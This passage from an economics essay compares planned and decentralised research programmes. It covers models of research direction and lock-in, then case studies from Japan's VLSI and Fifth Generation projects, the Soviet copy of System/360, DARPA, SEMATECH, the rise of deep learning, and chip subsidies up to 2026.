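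Suppose that the treatment takes half as long to invent as the vaccine. If many companies are working, both inventions will arrive soon, so society gains most by having the vaccine first. But each company has only a small chance of making the second invention, so it cares mainly about making the first one. In the time it would take to earn an expected 10 from the vaccine, it can earn an expected 12 from treatments. Raising all the rewards makes this problem worse, because it attracts more companies.

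Bryan and colleagues estimated that a planner would have had 74% more companies working on vaccines in the first six months of the Covid-19 pandemic. Most of the gap would disappear if companies could collect the full value of a vaccine to society, so racing between companies was the smaller cause. The estimate depends on how the model values projects that companies never attempted.

Advance promises to buy a vaccine, targeted subsidies and permission for joint research could all help, but whoever designs them must know which neglected project deserves support. Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, find that a policy can correct companies' choice of research only if it accounts for inventions they could have made but did not. Patents and prizes that ignore those inventions may fail. The need for a vaccine was obvious in 2020, but to support an invention nobody has imagined,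 a planner would need the kind of foresight that Popper ruled out.

The economist Daron Acemoglu has modelled a related bias against technologies that will be useful only later. If a company improves such a technology today, a rival may have improved it further by the time customers want it. Companies therefore put too much effort into the technology that is profitable now, and a planner would choose a more varied set of projects. Researchers who follow their own interests instead of the largest profit partly correct the bias, and subsidies could too. Bryan and colleagues cite work on climate policy in which Acemoglu and others showed that subsidies to inventors can change the direction of invention.

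### Lock-in to an early standard

Independent choices can also leave everyone with an inferior technology. W. Brian Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) modelled competition between technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Suppose technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while B starts at 8 and gains 0.2. The first user chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and so on. After 100 adoptions, A is worth 20. B would have been worth 28 if everyone had chosen it, but it is still worth only 8 to the next user, so a small subsidy will not persuade anyone to switch.

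Chance can decide which technology wins when users have different tastes. Suppose that half of them initially value A at 10 and B at 8, the other half have the opposite preference, and each adoption of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. Users choose their favourite until the other technology leads by more than 20 adoptions, and from then on everybody chooses the leader. The lead depends on the order in which users happen to arrive. An observer who knew every preference could predict that one technology would take over, but not which one. Since both improve by the same amount with each adoption, the observer could still forecast how useful the winner would be after a given number of further adoptions.

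Arthur suggests that petrol cars may have beaten steam cars in this way, after gaining a small lead between 1896 and 1898. Nobody can check whether steam would have been better, because steam cars were never developed as much.

The model also assumes that nobody owns either technology. An owner of B could sell it at a loss until it caught up, or persuade large customers to switch together. In *Unlocking Technology*, Spulber disputes claims of lock-in and notes that a European Commission claim about Microsoft proved inaccurate as alternatives such as Adobe Flash Player and Apple's iTunes grew. Some technologies become less attractive as their use spreads. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as good dam sites run out. Arthur's model predicts that competing technologies of this kind will share the market efficiently.

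A planner could pay for work on a technology before users had any reason to choose it. The thesis *Backing the Wrong Horse* models a central authority that controls adoption, and in that model intervention does better than a free market. But a planner who imposes a standard too early can lock everyone into the wrong technology.

### Known and unknown targets

Central direction is most promising when the target is clear and it is easy to tell whether a project has met it. A planner can then compare proposals, avoid needless duplication and pay for work that no company could profit from. Central direction also helps when parts from different suppliers must be ready at the same time, the problem that led the chip industry to write its roadmaps.

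When nobody knows what the best product will look like, local knowledge and second chances become more valuable. Decentralised development then has the advantage if trials are cheap, failures do little harm and teams hold different views.

Who is in charge also matters more in a centralised system. *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) finds that the quality of managers varies more over time in more centralised systems. If better managers bring faster progress, a field under one planner should advance less steadily than a field of many independent teams, and its progress should be harder to forecast.

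Planners may know what they want to build but not the best way to build it. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, thought parallel projects were most worthwhile when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. Many teams could then test small versions before one body chose which to build at full size. This works badly if small tests are misleading, and some AI methods seem to show their full advantage only in large training runs. Each team would need a lot of compute to test such methods fairly, so pursuing many approaches would be expensive.

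## Planned and decentralised programmes in computing and AI

Governments have tried both central planning and decentralised funding in computing, so the economists' models can be compared with real cases. The most closely matched cases are two projects run by Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI). It organised one in 1976 to make denser chips and started the other in 1982 to build a new kind of computer. Some companies took part in both.

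| | VLSI project | Fifth Generation project |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 1976–1980 | 1982–1992 |
| Who chose the approach | MITI and five computer makers | MITI and a central institute, ICOT |
| Aim | Chips good enough to match IBM's next computers | Parallel computers that reason by logic |
| Cost | About 73 billion yen, 29 billion of it public | About 54 billion yen |
| Result | Better chip-making and a rising share of the world market | Working prototypes with few users outside research |

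### The VLSI project

Very-large-scale integration (VLSI) means putting more than 100,000 components on a chip. In the mid-1970s, as Japanese companies were starting to make thousand-bit memory chips, news reached Japan that Americans were working on a million-bit chip. According to Shimura's *The Man Behind the Scenes of the VSLI Project* (2016), the University of Tokyo professor Shoji Tanaka thought only a national project could close such a gap, and he pressed for one in a December 1974 report.

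Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba joined the project. Sigurdson (2004), in *VLSI Revisited*, explains that they were Japan's makers of general-purpose computers, which MITI considered important for national security. About a hundred researchers moved into a joint laboratory on NEC's premises, with a separate entrance and dining room so that NEC would gain no advantage from hosting them. Each company designed its own products, while the laboratory focused on basic problems that all five shared, such as printing finer lines and improving silicon crystals. In the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation*, the laboratory's director, Yasuo Tarui, attributes its success partly to this focus.

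The planners' main technical forecast was wrong. Like many engineers of the time, they expected printing with light to reach its limit and chipmakers to need electron beams by the 1980s. *Basic Technology for VLSI (Part II)* (Tarui, 1980) describes several electron-beam machines from the laboratory and one that used X-rays. Independent companies, including Bell Laboratories, IBM and several Japanese firms, were also developing electron-beam machines in the 1970s, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, so decentralised research would probably not have avoided the mistake.

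A machine that used light turned out to be more valuable than the electron-beam machines. The project paid Nikon to build a prototype stepper, a machine that projects a reduced image of one chip onto the wafer, moves along and repeats. At the time, the American company GCA held about 90% of the world market for steppers. Nikon introduced its own stepper in 1980 and Canon did so in 1983, and for some years the two almost dominated the market. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Impressive Achievements in Microfabrication Equipment* quotes Shoichiro Yoshida, who worked on the prototype and later ran Nikon, as calling its success in the world market a gift from the project. The electron-beam machines were also used, to make the masks that carry a chip's pattern.

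Japan's share of the world chip market rose from 28% in 1975 to 52% in 1988, according to METI, the ministry that succeeded MITI. Products that used the project's results brought in more than 2.2 trillion yen in the five years from 1983. But the ministry has reason to overstate its own project's success, and we can't tell from sales figures how much the companies would have sold without it. In its early years the project added research money worth 3% to 4% of Japanese companies' chip sales, a significant amount but hardly enough to explain why their market share nearly doubled. The companies also controlled quality well and paid for new factories with income from their other businesses.

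Sigurdson reports that some company insiders thought only the equipment makers had benefited. In their view, the project concentrated on memory chips for large computers and neglected microprocessors and software, where American companies later did best. Sigurdson also credits MITI's officials with foreseeing the next ten years of the industry, but this praise is hard to reconcile with their forecast about electron beams.

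Without the project, the five companies would probably have done much of the same research separately and depended on American equipment for longer. They would very likely still have become major producers of memory chips, since they were already in the business and demand was clear.

### The Fifth Generation project

By 1982 Japanese companies had nearly caught up with IBM, and MITI looked for a goal that nobody had reached. It set up ICOT, a research institute with staff from the computer makers, to build machines based on logic programming, in which a person states facts and rules, such as "a parent of a parent is a grandparent", and the computer works out what follows. Logic seemed a natural way to use machines with many processors, because the processors could explore different lines of reasoning at once.

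*Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, by Haridi and Sundström, says the project combined two goals. One was to develop tools for applications that reason with knowledge, for which planners expected growing demand from the 1990s onwards. The other was to build parallel computers fast enough to run them. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the cost at 54.15 billion yen ($417 million) and the staff at around 100 young engineers. That is about 5 billion yen a year, compared with 18 billion for the VLSI project.

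ICOT worked in three stages and planned each one in detail only after seeing the results of the one before. It could therefore change its designs, but logic programming remained the basis throughout.

The project's machines worked, and *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel, 1992) praised ICOT for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software, and for its enormous gains from parallelism. Some of the evaluators had close ties with the institute. *ICOT Evaluation Report* (Tick, 1992), for example, acknowledges that Tick had spent a year there on a visitor's grant. The project's main problem was that few people outside research wanted to run logic programs. ICOT gave its software away, and after the project ended it adapted its programming language to ordinary Unix computers. ICOT closed in March 1995, according to KubeDojo's *The Japanese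 Threat*.

Hooker (2020) explains in *The Hardware Lottery* that while general-purpose chips were improving quickly, the next generation could soon overtake a specialised machine. If general-purpose chips double in speed every two years, a specialised machine designed to be five times as fast as current chips loses its lead in less than five years, part of which is spent designing it.

ICOT was right that AI would need highly parallel computers, but those computers now run neural networks, which learn from examples, and few run logic programs. The VLSI project could recover from its wrong forecast because finer lines were useful however a company printed them, and the companies doing the research planned to use the results themselves. The Fifth Generation's hardware and software both depended on one idea about how machines should reason, and no customers were waiting for either.

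The outcome doesn't prove that the choice was foolish. A project with a one-in-ten chance of creating a large new industry can be worth 54 billion yen even though it will probably fail. Without the programme, the computer makers would probably have gone on building IBM-compatible machines, while university researchers explored logic programming on a smaller scale.

### The Soviet copy of IBM's System/360

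IBM announced System/360 in 1964 as a family of computers that could all run the same programs. Soviet computers came in many incompatible designs, and in 1966 Soviet economists proposed a unified family. Planners chose to copy IBM's design, although some prominent computer scientists wanted to develop a Soviet one such as the BESM or the Minsk, according to Wikipedia (2013).

It is unclear when the planners made their decision. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review*, notes that the official history dated it to December 1969, but that a senior official had revealed it at least five years earlier. The CIA thought the final choice came in 1969, when five East European countries joined the programme, but that work on some models must already have been under way. According to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum, the institute of Sergei Lebedev, who had designed the BESM computers, led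 the early work.

The planners hoped that copying IBM's machines would save development time and let them use the many programs written for those machines. They also wanted Eastern Europe to buy fewer Western computers. But a copied design still requires parts that another factory may be unable to make reliably. The CIA's 1970s report *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* described the programme as in serious trouble and at least three years behind schedule.

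Production started in 1972, eight years after IBM's announcement, when IBM was already selling the next generation. If computers double in performance for their price every two years, a copy that arrives eight years late has one-sixteenth the performance of a new machine at the same price. A country that reliably repeats the process with the same delay will stay that far behind.

The programme's members eventually made more than 15,000 of the computers. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978) judged the family to be of considerable technological, political and economic importance, though backward by Western and Japanese standards. Because Soviet planners set prices, even a full account of the programme's cost would be difficult to compare with a Western budget.

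The scientists who objected had a reasonable case. Levin gives target speeds of 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000 operations per second for the first three Unified System models in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)*. The BESM-6, a Soviet design in production by 1968, ran at about a million. But building on it would have meant writing a great deal of software that IBM's customers already had, so Soviet users might have ended up with faster computers but less software.

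### Strategic Computing

The Fifth Generation project alarmed the American government. In 1983 DARPA, the research agency of the Department of Defense, started the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over ten years. It aimed to develop machine intelligence through three military applications: a driverless vehicle for the army, an automated assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help the navy manage battles.

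DARPA's managers chose the applications and the timetable, and worked backwards from each application to the technology it required. A driverless vehicle, for example, needed software that could recognise a road, the software needed a fast computer, and the computer needed new chips. Universities and companies proposed many of the methods, so the programme was only partly centralised.

A plan of this kind needs every layer to be ready on time. If each of four layers independently has a 70% chance of being ready, all four will be ready only 24% of the time. The chip industry's roadmaps coordinated suppliers in a similar way, but most of those suppliers were extending trends with a long record, which machine vision lacked. In a 1985 demonstration, the army's vehicle followed about a kilometre of road at walking pace, and it was still far from useful in battle. In the late 1980s, new managers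 moved money from AI to high-performance computing.

The money still supported useful research. It helped pay for the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of simple processors, although Hooker recounts that its maker went bankrupt once DARPA's funding ran out. It also supported work on driverless vans at Carnegie Mellon University, where Dean Pomerleau trained a small neural network to steer one in the late 1980s. The planners mainly backed other approaches, but they had helped to support neural networks, which later became dominant. Without the initiative, DARPA would probably have continued to fund AI through smaller grants with no common deadline, as it had since the 1960s.

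### SEMATECH

By the mid-1980s American chipmakers were losing market share to Japan. In a National Academies report, Gordon Moore recalls that Andy Grove of Intel called the two countries' crossing trends "X curves". In 1987 the government and 14 companies founded SEMATECH, a research consortium to improve American chip manufacturing. Its budget was about $200 million a year, half from the Department of Defense and half from the members, who each paid 1% of their chip sales up to a limit of $15 million.

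SEMATECH's members and managers chose its work and changed it several times. At first they tested new machines and processes to shrink circuit lines from 0.80 to 0.25 microns. Later they gave more money to equipment makers, about $130 million of the 1991 budget compared with less than $30 million two years earlier. Three companies left in 1992 and 1993, complaining about this change.

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, tested two explanations of what SEMATECH did for its members:

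- **Commitment.** Some research benefits rivals so much that each company would rather let the others pay for it. A consortium commits them all to paying, so total research spending should rise.
- **Sharing.** Companies would otherwise pay for the same tests several times over. A consortium runs each test once, so spending should fall.

Irwin and Klenow compared Sematech members with other American chip companies, allowing for each firm's usual level of research spending, its age and industry-wide changes from year to year. Membership seemed to cut research spending by about 1.4% of sales. The members in the sample had sales of $20.7 billion in 1991, so the cut was about $300 million a year, or 9% of the research spending of all the firms studied. Irwin and Klenow took this as support for the idea that members were sharing research, and argued that companies have every reason to share costs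 without a subsidy.

*SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang 2003) found serious problems with the estimate. Only 38 of the 71 companies in the sample manufactured integrated circuits, and the sample included only six of SEMATECH's 14 members. When Flamm and Wang repeated one calculation with the original data, they found a reduction of 0.01 percentage points instead of the published 1.04, although another calculation matched the published result. They then added 46 companies and five more years of data, but the results still varied with the method. Their evidence suggests that members spent somewhat less on research, but the amount is very uncertain.

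Flamm and Wang also show that sharing research can increase total spending on it. Suppose each of two companies must spend $60 million on preliminary work and $40 million on its own product, which would earn $90 million. Alone, each would lose $10 million, so neither starts. If they split the preliminary work, each spends $70 million and gains $20 million. Sharing raises total research spending from nothing to $140 million. A change in spending is therefore not enough to determine which explanation is right, or whether the subsidy was justified.

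American chipmakers recovered after 1987, but the dollar had also fallen, a trade agreement had limited Japanese competition, and the market had shifted from memory towards microprocessors. In 1989 European companies and governments started a consortium called JESSI, and later cut its budget from about $3.5 billion to $2.4 billion. Sigurdson reports that Europe's share of the world market fell in the first half of the 1990s. Crediting SEMATECH with America's gain would mean, by the same reasoning, blaming JESSI for Europe's loss, and the evidence doesn't safely support either conclusion.

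The best evidence in SEMATECH's favour is that its members kept paying after the subsidy ended in 1996, and paid more than before, so they evidently found it worthwhile by then. It is harder to say whether they would have founded it without public money. The government had also exempted them from some competition rules, which might have been enough to persuade them.

### Deep learning and the hardware lottery

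No ministry planned the rise of deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. Most of its components are decades old. Hooker dates backpropagation, the method for adjusting a network's connections, to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and 1988. Kunihiko Fukushima, who worked for Japan's public broadcaster, published an early design for networks that recognise images around 1980. Yet from the 1960s to the mid-1980s most AI researchers worked with symbols and rules, and neural networks remained a minority interest long after that.

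Several unrelated funders kept the work going. Yann LeCun developed networks that read handwriting at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, while Jürgen Schmidhuber's group worked in Switzerland. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began to support a small group of researchers led by Geoffrey Hinton. Much of this money was public, but a researcher turned down by one funder could try another, as in the models where a project needs only one approval. There was no overall budget and no agreed aim beyond making the networks work.

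The necessary hardware came from video games. Graphics processing units (GPUs) draw moving images by performing the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. Neural networks need very similar arithmetic, and ordinary processors of the time were much less suited to it. Hooker compares a 2012 Google project, which used 16,000 processor cores to learn to recognise cats, with one a year later that did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs. In 2012 Hinton and two students trained AlexNet, the network whose contest result persuaded many researchers, in under a week on two GPUs made for games.

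Hooker calls this a hardware lottery, in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks eventually won, but they had lost for decades, and both government planners and private investors had passed them over. Engineers built special machines for AI in the 1980s, but most that reached operation, including the Fifth Generation's, favoured logic programming. Chips designed for neural networks followed in the 1990s but failed because they cost too much to develop and had no mass market.

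The delay may have had other causes. If computing per dollar doubles every two years, the price of AlexNet's two graphics cards would have bought about a thousandth of the speed in 1992, and training would have taken around 16 years. A project with a hundred times the money could have trained the network in about two months, but the 1.2 million labelled photographs that AlexNet learned from did not exist. A government that had invested heavily in neural networks in 1982 might, like ICOT, have had few results ten years later.

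Now that neural networks dominate AI, Google and others design chips to speed up the matrix multiplication that these networks need. Methods that rely on other operations run relatively slowly on these chips. Suppose that a new method needs half as many operations as the standard one, but existing chips perform its operations at a tenth of the speed. The method will take five times as long, although on suitable hardware it could be twice as fast. Hooker estimates that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and few investors would fund one for a method that runs slowly on existing chips.

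The capsule network, a design meant to help computers recognise objects from different angles, may have lost out because of the hardware available. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and Google's AI chips. It may also be a weaker idea. Hooker accepts that nobody can easily tell how an idea would have done on different hardware, so it is impossible to count how many good ones have lost out this way. Independent teams that all buy the same chips have a strong reason to choose the same method, even though they are free to choose different ones.

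### Chip subsidies in different countries

Comparing many countries avoids relying on one famous project. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026; first published in 2024) used software to classify the text of policies in a trade policy database, and identified 58 that supported chip manufacturing in 17 countries between 2010 and 2022. China spent by far the most in dollars, but South Korea spent more relative to the size of its economy. Goldberg and colleagues conclude that China's support was not exceptional for a market of its size.

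The Chinese figure is rough because provinces pay for much of the support, and the estimate of their spending comes from a market research firm whose methods are unknown. The researchers therefore also estimated subsidies indirectly, by looking for production costs lower than a country's technology and other conditions would explain. China did not stand out by that method either, but the result depends on the model correctly accounting for everything else that affects costs.

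Taiwan, home of the leading chip manufacturer TSMC, had no new policies in the database, but its government had supported the industry much earlier. In the 1970s it set up a pilot plant with technology from the American company RCA, then passed what it had learned to private companies, and in 1987 it established TSMC. A comparison of recent subsidies would miss this earlier support and wrongly suggest that Taiwan's chip industry was built by the free market alone.

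Governments were important in the early years of the industry nearly everywhere. In the United States, the armed forces bought 72% of all integrated circuits in 1965. The army, navy and air force each backed a different way of connecting large numbers of transistors before the silicon integrated circuit won. American support was therefore public and decentralised. The military also required contractors to share what they learned.

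Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all got it from American companies. China used many of the same policies for decades with much less success, and in the early 2020s it had about 7% of world chip fabrication, none of it at the frontier. One explanation is that American companies had little reason to share their technology with China until its market became large enough to give it bargaining power. The contrast suggests that a good plan and plenty of money are not enough for a country that can't learn from the leaders. With so few countries, though, it is hard to separate the effect of access to technology from the effects of other differences between them.

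METI makes a comparison less favourable to China, reporting that subsidies to Chinese chip companies came to between 1.3% and 4.1% of their sales in 2009–2017, while the five companies in Japan's VLSI project received at most 0.3% to 0.5% of theirs. But those five were conglomerates whose products ranged from televisions to power equipment, so dividing by their total sales makes the support for chips look smaller than it was.

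Faster progress is only one reason for such subsidies. Bown and Wang (2024) point to the risk of concentrating so much production in a few parts of East Asia. A factory built to reduce that risk may be worth its cost even if it never makes a better chip than TSMC.

### China and the United States in 2026

Like the VLSI project, China's chip programme has a known target. TSMC has already shown that its most advanced chips can be made, so Chinese planners can work out which machines and materials they lack. In 2014 the central government created a chip investment fund, the "Big Fund", which Goldberg and colleagues put at $47 billion. Most provinces also have their own chip programmes. However, the five Japanese companies in the VLSI project could buy the best American equipment, and Sigurdson mentions an estimate that they spent between a quarter and a third of the project's money on it. Export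 controls prevent Chinese companies from doing the same.

Chinese AI is much less centralised. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, Moonshot raised money from private investors, and each chooses its own methods. Both publish their models' weights, so rivals can build on them, much as Polanyi's puzzle-solvers build on one another's moves. The state has more influence over hardware, since it pays for chip factories and has pressed companies to buy Chinese chips. If those chips suit some methods better than others, the government will unintentionally influence which methods companies choose.

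The leading Chinese models are only months behind the American ones, while Chinese chip factories are several years behind TSMC. The two tasks differ too much for this comparison to show that competition works better than planning. AI developers can learn from a rival's papers and models, whereas a chipmaker needs machines that only a few foreign companies can build and skills that engineers learn over years in a factory.

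In the United States, a few private companies train the most capable models and pay for them with investors' money and sales. The government has become more involved since 2022, when Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which set aside $39 billion to encourage chip production. In 2025 the government took a stake of about 10% in Intel. It also decides which AI chips companies may sell abroad, and by 2026 its influence extended to AI developers. Rules about testing or selling a model steer companies but leave the technical approach to them. Telling companies which models to build, or dividing the available chips between them, would be much closer to central planning.

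AI development by companies is only narrowly decentralised, even without government direction. Each company plans its own work centrally, and all of them train large neural networks, mostly Transformers, on a few kinds of chip. If that approach reached its limits, progress could slow at all of them at once. University groups try a wider range of ideas, but few have enough compute to test them at large scale.

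### Which programmes become famous

The Fifth Generation project had a name, a budget and a closing date, so historians can easily identify it as a failure. Failures in decentralised research leave much less of a record, because a grant runs out or a student changes subject and nobody writes a history of the approach. Neural networks were one of hundreds of minority ideas with patient supporters in the 1980s, and they are famous because they succeeded. Comparing the Fifth Generation project with neural networks therefore sets one planned programme, notable partly for its ambition, against the best result of a very large number of unplanned ones.

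Japan's VLSI project is well known because the country's chip industry did well afterwards. Foreign governments copied the project before anyone had established how much it had contributed to that success.

Most of the programmes are also hard to classify as planned or decentralised. MITI's planners left product design to the companies, DARPA's contractors proposed their own methods, and SEMATECH's members went on competing. Deep learning depended on public grants and on chips that Nvidia had developed according to its own central plan. A historian can therefore make either approach look more successful by reclassifying one or two cases.

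No one can observe how Japan's semiconductor industry would have developed without the VLSI project. SEMATECH comes closest to having a control group, the companies that didn't join, but they had their own reasons for staying out, and some of them probably benefited from its work. A government could get better evidence by randomly assigning similar research problems to either a single director or independent teams. This would require dozens of small projects, and the result might still not apply to one as large as the VLSI project.
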